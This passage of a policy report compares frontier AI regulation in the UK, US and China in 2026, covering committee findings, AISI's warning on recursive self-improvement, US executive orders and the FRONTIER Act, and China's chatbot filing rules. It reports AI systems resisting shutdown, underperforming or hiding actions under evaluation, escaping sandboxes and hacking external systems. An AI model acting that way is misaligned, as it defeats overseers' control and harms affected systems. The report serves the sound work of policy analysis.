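1. no definition of unacceptable harms or of the level of risk the country will accept
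2. no statutory power to obtain access to models
3. no independent verification of developers' safety claims
4. weak controls on training, containment and the use of models inside companies before release
5. no duty to produce evidence of safety before release
6. no mandatory reporting of incidents
7. no power to restrict or halt deployment
8. weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, as with open-weight models
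9. inadequate liability and redress
10. weak protection for whistleblowers

The evidence for these gaps varies in strength. The lack of legal powers to get access to a model or halt it is not in serious doubt, because anyone can check whether a power exists. It is much harder to know how often companies would release a dangerous model when no one has those powers. Former employees described commercial pressure and contracts that discouraged people from speaking up, but people who resigned over safety are not a typical sample of staff. The companies told MPs that they would not release an unsafe model. The committee's best answer, as summarised by SCL, the Society for Computers and Law, was that companies judge their own systems and apply different thresholds, so their assurances mean different things.

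The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a statutory regulator separate from AISI. The regulator could require independent checks, pause high-risk training or testing, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide how much risk to accept, and AISI would supply the technical evidence. One practical reason to separate AISI from the regulator is that developers may tell AISI less if it can also punish them. Developers might still withhold some information, because they would know that AISI's findings could reach the regulator.

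Both committees want a statute, a new regulator and clearer liability for developers, and the business committee also calls for a framework of digital rights. But they would give the regulator different work. Only one of the ten gaps, on liability and redress, directly concerns people whom AI has already harmed. The power to stop the release of a dangerous model does little for a worker whom ordinary software has wrongly flagged for discipline. If an agent escapes from a laboratory before it is sold, a regime built around harmful uses may act too late.

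If Parliament created one regulator for both purposes, it would also have to decide which work gets scarce technical staff first. Neither committee can decide that alone, and the government has not accepted the need for such a regulator.

### AISI's letter to the Prime Minister

On 29 November AISI's directors added their own warning in a letter to Andy Burnham, who had been prime minister since July. The government published the letter the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of parliamentary committees.

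The directors were concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems without human involvement. Companies already use their models to help make the next ones, and the directors wrote that the prospect of removing people from that process had come much closer in recent months. They believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them (LBC, *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*). They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

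This is a careful judgement about a trend by people who test the models, not a finding that anyone has lost control. The directors warned that signs of self-improvement may become available only after the process has begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relayed a Politico report. This matters for British policy because the UK's approach assumes that the institute will see a danger early enough for Parliament to act. If the directors are right, that assumption is weakest for the danger that worries them most. AISI also has no legal right to see how a company uses its models internally, where self-improvement would presumably start.

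A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before made the warning more urgent. Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI, although investigators had not yet identified them. He also said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Part of that rise may reflect greater alertness, and he gave no breakdown, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. AI had seemed "largely peripheral" for him when he took office, according to the Financial Times, as quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*

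### Four guardrails and a Manchester Compact

Burnham's answer on 30 November was an international agreement. The UK takes on the presidency of the G20 for 2027, and he wants its members to sign a Manchester Compact on AI safety at their summit in that city on 27 and 28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails for it:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
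- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept from bad actors.

Burnham's guardrails on control, openness and independent checks address many of the gaps the business committee identified, but the committee wants British law and Burnham is asking for international agreement. None of the four guardrails mentions discrimination, the explanation of a decision or a right to challenge one. The fourth is broad enough to include them but too vague to oblige anyone to act. Compared with the White Paper's five principles, Burnham's list puts safety first, keeps transparency and part of accountability, and leaves fairness and contestability to domestic law.

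The proposal needs support from other countries. China, the US and the EU all belong to the G20, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) stresses that the UK needs the backing of Washington and Beijing. President Trump, however, has dismissed calls for guardrails. Britain's main asset is AISI, whose expertise Burnham has offered to other countries. Tom Ough of UnHerd, also quoted by The Week, thinks the UK could gain more influence by backing open-weight models and building many more data centres. Backing open-weight models would be hard to reconcile with the business committee's concern about releases that nobody can reverse.

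### What the government has and has not promised

In 2024 the new Labour government said it would seek binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but it has not introduced a bill. On 23 September 2026, Narayan wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). Breese (2026) reported two weeks later that ministers were struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address. When the Liaison Committee asked Burnham about an AI Bill on 30 November, he indicated that common international principles should come first.

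The position in early December 2026 was as follows.

| Subject | Committed | Not committed |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens rules for essential services and brings in data centres | An AI Bill, or a date for one |
| Regulators | Keep relying on existing specialist regulators | A new AI regulator with power to stop training or a release |
| Testing | Share £500 million between frontier testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils | A legal right for AISI to test models |
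| International rules | Seek the Manchester Compact; publish AISI's proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami | Binding force for the Compact, or a domestic fallback if talks fail |
| Government | A Cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham chairs | – |

The cyber bill would make organisations report serious attacks within 24 hours. It would also let ministers add requirements later, but Burnham conceded that it does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI. The bill would mostly protect possible victims of an attack and would not regulate the training of the model behind it.

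### The case against legislating now

The best argument for delay is the speed of the technology. If a bill took two years from first draft to commencement and AISI's five-month doubling trend held, models would by then be completing hacking tasks about 28 times as long as those they could complete when drafting began. Detailed rules could be obsolete before they took effect, and Parliament might find them difficult to repeal once companies had built compliance departments around them. The EU has already had to postpone its high-risk duties. In 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee gave similar advice, saying that the UK should "regulate proportionately" and begin with accredited standards and common auditing methods, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*.

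The same peers feared that a narrow focus on safety would make the UK less competitive and leave it dependent on foreign technology, and they warned that the largest companies could capture the regulator, as SCL reported. Rules designed around today's leading laboratories might favour those laboratories. The business committee acknowledged that companies based in the US and China develop most of the advanced models, and a developer that disliked a British law could delay its products in the UK or stop cooperating with AISI. On this view, a G20 agreement would achieve more than a national law, and a statute passed before such an agreement might need rewriting.

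The speed of AI development is a good reason to avoid detailed technical rules, but a weaker reason to withhold basic powers. A right to inspect a model, or a duty to report when one escapes from a test, does not go out of date when models improve. Britain's limited reach is a more serious objection. A British regulator could stop a service in the UK but could not easily stop a training run in California, and nobody knows how many developers would leave the market rather than accept an inspection. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, told ITPro that the UK should consider making transparency a condition of operating there. The EU will provide some evidence of how developers respond to such requirements, since its AI Office can already demand information from the same companies.

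Burnham told MPs that the world could not wait until the November 2027 summit to act, but he offered no domestic measure aimed at developers in the meantime. AISI has to keep the companies' goodwill while the case for regulating them grows, which *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) calls "a delicate path". The business committee argues that international talks must not delay safeguards at home, and it has asked ministers to publish their negotiating objectives for the G20 by 18 February 2027.

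## The United States: federal restraint, executive power and state laws

Burnham's Manchester Compact needs the support of the US government, which has resisted binding rules for AI developers for nearly two years. The United States has no general AI statute. Presidents make federal AI policy mostly through executive orders, which direct government agencies and bind companies only where an existing law allows it. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on frontier models. The country therefore has at least two strategies, and since December 2025 the federal government has been trying to stop the states from carrying out theirs.

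### The case for federal restraint

The Trump administration argues that leadership over China is itself a safety goal. A model that can find flaws in a hospital's software is useful both for defending the hospital and for attacking it, so the country that gets such a model first can repair its systems before a rival exploits them. A rule that slows American developers does nothing to slow Chinese ones, and on this view it makes Americans less safe, whatever its authors intended. The administration's AI Action Plan, in the text reposted by Chiang, calls technological dominance a "national security imperative". Jay Clayton, who has coordinated federal AI policy since October 2026, told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*

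The administration also says that early rules freeze a young technology, as opponents of an early AI bill argue in Britain. Companies would keep spending money on the dangers a legislature had listed even after the risks had changed. Existing law also covers much of the harm. Breaking into a computer is a crime whether or not AI helped, and the president has told prosecutors to prioritize such cases.

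The argument about China is most convincing in cyber defence, where even a few weeks' head start gives engineers time to fix flaws. It is much weaker for loss of control. An OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and America's lead over China did not prevent the attack. A lead gives developers time to make their models safer, but no federal rule requires them to use it that way.

### From Biden's order to the Action Plan

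President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. The order mainly instructed federal agencies to protect privacy, reduce algorithmic discrimination and deal with disruption to jobs while promoting innovation, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. Biden also used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some control over industry for national defence, to require developers to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests.

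President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. This removed the main federal duty aimed at frontier developers, and the administration did not replace it with anything binding.

Its AI Action Plan, released on 23 July 2025, set tasks for agencies and stressed export controls, intellectual property and security screening as protection against foreign adversaries (Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, 2025). Trump signed three executive orders with it: one to speed up the building of data centres, one to promote exports of American AI, and one requiring agencies to buy only language models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and "ideological neutrality" (Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*). None of these texts imposed new duties on developers that did not sell to the government.

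### CAISI, the NSA and voluntary testing

Biden's government had also created the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency in the Commerce Department. NIST signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that those agreements did not cover every frontier company or provide for the public to see the results.

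In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institute had worked on guidance and tests for the safety of advanced AI in general. CAISI focuses more narrowly on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It became the industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing, and it also evaluates foreign models. Like its predecessor, it depends on developers' consent.

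A year later Trump gave the most important decisions about testing to a different agency, the National Security Agency (NSA). Under Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), officials develop classified tests of a model's hacking abilities, and the NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether its unfinished model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose together which partners get early access, so that those partners can find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

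The developer can refuse at every step. The order explicitly states that it does not authorise licensing or any requirement for approval before release. The lobbying firm BGR reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that an earlier draft asked for 90 days of access, while some in the industry wanted 14, and that the draft left the Commerce Secretary out of the consultations. The final order restored him, through NIST, but only as someone the lead agencies must consult.

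The NSA is suited to this work because it knows how foreign states attack American networks, and CAISI could not put that knowledge into public tests. But outsiders cannot check a classified threshold, and the order covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that escaped its developer's control, might never qualify if it was not exceptionally good at hacking.

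Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, the definition is too narrow or 30 days is too short. It also contrasted the order with the administration's demand that Anthropic suspend access to frontier AI with advanced hacking abilities. The administration has therefore combined a public policy of voluntary cooperation with forceful intervention in one case. Developers have reason to cooperate if they think refusal might bring such an intervention, but they can't read the rules for it in advance.

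### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The summer's security incidents led Trump to ask more of the companies. On 29 September 2026 he and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being his preferred name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

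- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it acts as its developer intends) during training and use, and that stop it from hacking other systems unintentionally
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

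The accord is a promise by the companies, with no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. It addresses a common criticism of self-regulation by bringing in outside auditors, but each company chooses its own auditor, which reports to the company's board. In the text quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the companies also accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

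The list of signatories suggests how much the accord's lack of penalties matters. Meta signed the accord but not the EU's Code of Practice, which a regulator can use to judge whether a company has met its legal duties. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the Code, are not among the accord's six signatories.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force led by Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a senior Pentagon technology official and the head of the federal personnel office, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). They answer to Trump and his chief of staff. Within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027, they must report on AI's risks and opportunities and on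 the government's role. They will also look at how companies report breaches and hacks, and at how the government could use its existing powers to respond better.

The force has no power over developers, and Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* notes that the administration is not presenting it as a regulator. Its leadership reflects an interest in national security and competition with China. These reports name no official responsible for civil rights among its leaders.

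### The state frontier laws

States justify their own AI laws by pointing out that Congress has debated AI for years without passing a law on frontier models, while the models have become much more capable. States have long had the power to protect their residents, and California is home to several of the leading developers. A state disclosure law can also benefit the rest of the country, because anyone can read the safety plan a company publishes for California. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls state lawmakers "a backstop for tech accountability" while Congress stalls.

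California's SB 53 came first, signed by Governor Gavin Newsom in September 2025 and in effect since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold Biden had used, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law also requires reports on new models and serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers.

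New York's RAISE Act also uses the 10²⁶ threshold. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so its main duties did not yet apply in early December 2026.

Illinois went further in one respect with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits. The bill had passed by June 2026, when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared state laws with a federal draft. Under a law that relies on disclosure alone, a developer could publish an excellent safety plan and quietly ignore part of it, which an annual audit makes harder to hide.

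California's SB 813, as State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, proposed that the state approve private expert bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, but it would help a developer defend itself against lawsuits over injury or damage. The bill's supporters hoped that specialists could update their standards faster than legislators. The danger is that certifiers would compete for developers' business by being lenient.

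The states cannot run the NSA's classified tests, so they are poorly placed to judge some of the risks they regulate. A California law also in effect makes policy for people in Ohio, who have no vote in California. These are reasons for Congress to write a federal law, but they do not show that the country would be safer with neither state nor federal law.

### The federal campaign against state laws

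In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws before it had agreed on any rules of its own. The moratorium was part of a budget bill, and the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

Trump then tried to achieve something similar without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. It puts legal and financial pressure on states but requires nothing of AI developers. The Justice Department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, as Pillsbury reported, and Colorado replaced the law before any court ruled.

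On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a non-binding legislative framework. In July the FTC requested comments on a proposed policy statement under which existing federal law would override state laws like Colorado's where they conflict.

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, normally needs a statute from Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to preempt state AI laws. His argument about the president is strong, because the December order only directs lawyers to challenge state laws in court and attaches conditions to funding. The FTC's theory was still untested at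 the end of November. Even weak lawsuits can influence states, though, because defending a law is expensive and a legislature may prefer to soften it.

The best argument for preemption is the burden of complying with many different state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions, and that some $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. About 94 percent of the estimated saving therefore depends on a forecast that state laws would noticeably slow adoption. So far, only a few state laws deal with frontier models in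 particular, and they have similar aims.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed attempt to replace the patchwork is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. It grew out of a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released in June 2026. That draft would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the narrower bill on 23 July.

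The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. This is ten times the EU's threshold, so the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, at 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, would fall into the EU's strictest class but outside the American bill. The duties increase with the developer's size, measured over the previous three years, and each tier in this table also has the duties of the tiers above it.

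| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly independent audit; register with the government; report on risks from internal use |
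| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a government-licensed organisation to judge whether the safeguards are good enough |

These duties cover transparency, independent checks and incident reporting. A yearly auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own framework, which a developer could do even if the framework were poor. A licensed verifier checks whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers and set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so developers would no longer decide entirely for themselves what is adequate.

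The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of conduct, such as helping to make a weapon or escaping human control. Safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model had a one in a thousand chance of causing $100 billion of damage, the expected loss would be $100 million, and a popular commercial model could easily bring benefits worth more than that. The verifiers and the Under Secretary would have to decide how to put a monetary value on deaths, and whether a good average outcome justifies a small chance of an enormous disaster, because the bill does not address either question.

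Another weakness of the threshold is that the Under Secretary may raise it but not lower it. If better methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could order a developer to stop training, releasing or using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on those grounds. The power to intervene would protect the public, while requirements for written findings, deadlines and court review would protect companies from improvised demands.

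### Ceiling or floor

The bill's preemption clause covers the same three areas as its duties. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency, independent checks or incident reporting related to catastrophic risks. They could still enforce general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect children and set conditions for their own purchases. California could therefore apply its civil rights law to a landlord who screens tenants with AI, but could not require OpenAI to publish a safety framework.

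The sponsors intended the clause to override older state laws, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of its targets. However, the word "new" leaves some room to argue that older laws would survive. The clause is narrower than the one in the June draft but has no expiry date, so Congress would have to pass another law to restore these powers to the states.

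On 19 November 2026 Trahan proposed changing the July bill to "floor preemption", under which federal law would displace weaker state rules and leave more protective ones in place. If Congress required one audit a year and Illinois required two, the July bill would block the Illinois rule, while Trahan's version would let it stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises Politico's reporting that her version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Her office had not released the full text by 29 November. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

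A federal floor suits anyone who sees federal law as a minimum, but it removes most of what the industry hoped to gain, because developers would still have to follow the strictest state on each point. It could also be hard to tell which law is more protective. If one law requires faster incident reports and another has much heavier fines, a court or agency would have to decide which is stricter.

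### What the midterm elections changed

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. AI was a large part of the campaign. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

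The Democrats' majorities are large, but not large enough to make law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, four more than the party has. If Trump vetoed a bill, Congress could override him only with two-thirds of those voting in each house. If every member voted, that would take 290 representatives and 67 senators, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

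The new majority can investigate without the president's agreement. From January, Democratic committee chairs can summon executives and officials and demand documents about the summer's incidents. They can also try to add AI provisions to spending and defence bills that Trump would find hard to veto. A bill to regulate frontier models also has some chance. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, and Republicans and Democrats have formed a joint House caucus on AI safety. The accord could help too, because Trump would find it harder to reject mandatory outside audits after signing a document that recommends them and suggests they might one day be required by law.

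A federal law that overrides state laws without replacing their protections has become much less likely. Democrats also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of the government in six more states. If those states pass their own frontier AI laws, the industry will have more reason to accept a federal compromise.

### Which values the texts name

The values in federal policy changed abruptly in January 2025. Biden's order had treated safety, privacy and protection from algorithmic discrimination as parts of one programme. The Congressional Research Service sees a shift since then from AI safety, meaning making systems act in line with human values, to AI security, meaning protecting them from outside threats such as cyberattacks. The June 2026 order supports this view, as it mentions security throughout but never uses the words "safety", "fairness", "transparency"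 or "accountability".

Part of the older idea of safety has since returned. A presidential memorandum of 5 June directed national security agencies to make sure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Under the accord, companies are asked to monitor alignment as well as outside threats, with some accountability to auditors and boards. The administration therefore requires AI to be controllable when the government buys it, but relies on companies' promises for other customers.

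The state frontier laws and the FRONTIER Act give safety, transparency and accountability much more legal weight, but only for catastrophic risks. Public reports under these laws describe how a developer manages the risk of a cyberattack or a biological weapon, but they do not explain why a model scored a rejected borrower badly or give her a way to challenge the score. The FRONTIER Act mentions civil rights only where it lets states continue to enforce civil rights laws against those who use AI. Americans who want an explanation or a review of an AI-based decision must therefore rely on other state laws and on older federal statutes about credit, employment and discrimination.

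## China: state supervision of services, with development and security as joint aims

Before a company can offer a chatbot to the public in China, it must satisfy the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online content. Launching one in the United States requires no federal approval. The CAC supervises AI mainly through rules for particular kinds of service. A standards committee working under its guidance publishes advice on risks those rules do not yet cover.

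### The case for acting early and narrowly

Chinese policymakers generally treat AI as a powerful technology that the state can govern, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. They expect technical standards, regulation and official oversight to contain its risks. On this view, a country does not have to choose between racing ahead with AI and stopping its development, because identifiable companies build and run AI services and the state can attach conditions to each kind of service as its dangers become clear.

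Narrow rules are quick to write and to change. The CAC published draft rules for generative AI services in April 2023, and the final Interim Measures took effect that August. The draft had required all AI-generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer could have met. The final version instead told providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy. The European Commission proposed its AI Act two years before the CAC's draft, and the Act's high-risk duties will not begin until December 2027. The Act is far broader, but defenders of the Chinese approach can argue that regulating one kind of service at a time spares a government from having to resolve every issue at once.

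A check before launch can also prevent harm that a fine would only punish, and the regulator does not have to wait for a victim to notice the harm and complain. CNA reports that in 2023 Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules, and released a number of major products once the rules were in force.

The CAC can issue rules quickly because it does not need a vote in the legislature. But without that check, and with companies rarely challenging its rules in court, a bad rule may last until officials notice its flaws.

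### Development and security

Chinese officials usually name development and security together as their aims. The Interim Measures commit the state to giving the two equal weight. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated the formula on 15 September 2026, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sets out the aims of development and security in more detail. It comes from the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which writes many of China's AI standards. In the Chinese text, promoting innovation is the first priority, while preventing and defusing safety risks is both the starting point and the goal of governance. Officials can cite that sentence to approve a product or to hold it back, because it contains no rule for cases where the two aims conflict.

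Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, defends this openness in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). He argues that no fixed balance exists and that safeguards should be tightened or loosened according to the risks people find as they innovate. In practice, this leaves officials to decide the ranking case by case. In 2023 they held products back until rules were in place, but since early 2026, CNA reports, Beijing has pushed for the use of AI in every industry as a new source of growth.

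### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. TC260 uses "safety" in the English title of its framework, but the state news agency's report on the first version, Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024), translates the same word as "security". The UK's AI Safety Institute signalled a change of emphasis when it became the AI Security Institute, but *anquan* could be used in the Chinese translation of both names.

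*Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2025), a UN University report funded by the Chinese AI company SenseTime, warns that "security" has no universally accepted definition. In Chinese policy, *anquan* covers a robot injuring a nurse, the theft of a model's parameters and a chatbot writing something the Communist Party forbids. It also extends to trade, as TC260 lists some countries' export controls among the inherent risks of AI because those controls can cut off supplies of chips and software.

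TC260 discusses at length the risk of AI escaping human control. The South Korean outlet OhmyNews (2026) therefore oversimplifies when it says that Americans fear technology will escape human control, while China fears it will escape the order of state and society.

### How a chatbot reaches the market

The Interim Measures require a security assessment and a filing with the CAC for any service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this requirement covers almost every public chatbot. The Measures exempt AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in mainland China.

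The company first tests the chatbot's answers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* describes the national standard that the authorities finalised for these tests in April 2025. The standard lists 31 risks in five categories. The first category is violation of core socialist values, the Party's official list of civic and political ideals, and it includes calls to overthrow the state as well as terrorism and obscenity. The second is discrimination.

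A technical document that TC260 issued in February 2024, the forerunner of the standard, shows how the test works. The company prepares at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, and testers put at least 1,000 of them to the chatbot. At least 90 percent of its answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of questions that it should refuse. A company could meet both targets with a chatbot that refuses almost everything, so the chatbot may refuse no more than 5 percent of a third set, made up of legitimate questions.

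The company then sends its results to the CAC's provincial office, along with information about its training data and blocked keywords. Officials there review the file and can test the chatbot before they pass the case to Beijing. This filing works much like a licence, because a company that launches without completing it risks an order to take the service down. A company that builds an app on a model already on the CAC's list can use a shorter local registration. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the national filing and 435 apps the local registration, according to *2026: Preventing AI Doomsday?* (Cowhig, 2026). These figures come from a text written by ChatGPT that Cowhig posted, so they need checking against the CAC's own notices.

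Since 1 September 2025, providers have had to put a visible label on AI-generated content that could mislead people and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Social media platforms must check for the hidden label and, if they find it, warn their users.

This system gives the state control over what a public chatbot writes. It provides much less assurance about what the underlying model can do, because the test grades answers and does not measure whether the model could hack into a power station if someone gave it the tools. Because research is exempt, the rules also do not cover accidents inside a laboratory, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, although other laws would still apply to the hacking.

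Open-weight models are another gap, because Chinese developers increasingly publish their models' weights and the CAC cannot make someone in another country file before running a copy. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a testing sandbox at Britain's AISI, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. TC260 acknowledges that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that its developer cannot repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because their safeguards are hard for outsiders to audit.

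### Three versions of the Framework

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework deals with the risks that the filing test misses. TC260 has published a new version every September since 2024, during China's national cybersecurity week.

| Version | Main changes | Treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 9 September 2024 | Sets out risks within AI and risks in its use | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power |
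| 2.0, 15 September 2025 | Adds wider social risks, grades of risk and principles for trustworthy AI | The same might follow a sudden leap in intelligence; preventing loss of control becomes a principle |
| 3.0, 14 September 2026 | Treats agents and robots as separate sources of risk | Describes reported cases of models that resisted shutdown or deceived their testers |

Version 2.0 kept the structure of the first and added detail, as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) explains. SESEC is a European project that follows Chinese standards. The third version has five principles:

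- Encourage innovation, with supervised trials that leave room for error, but act promptly on threats to the public, the state or human survival.
- Grade risks by the setting, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use, and match the safeguards to the grade.
- Combine technical and managerial measures, and give developers, service providers and users separate responsibilities.
- Cooperate across borders and work towards a global framework with broad support.
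- Make AI trustworthy in use and prevent loss of control, so that it always stays under human control.

TC260 sorts the risks into three classes. Inherent risks come from flaws in models, algorithms, data or computing equipment, and include biased outputs and decisions that nobody can explain. Application risks arise when people use or abuse AI, for example by giving an agent too many permissions or using a model to automate cyberattacks. Derivative risks are the wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, and include the possibility that AI escapes human control.

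The most striking change in 3.0 is that it also lists loss of control among the inherent risks of today's models. TC260 cites industry reports of models that rewrote or disabled a shutdown script to continue a task. Other models deliberately did worse or concealed what they had done when they noticed they were being evaluated. Still others broke out of isolation and entered real external systems to improve their test scores. TC260 names no companies, but the last description fits the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, warned of the same kind of behaviour on 1 September, CNA reported.

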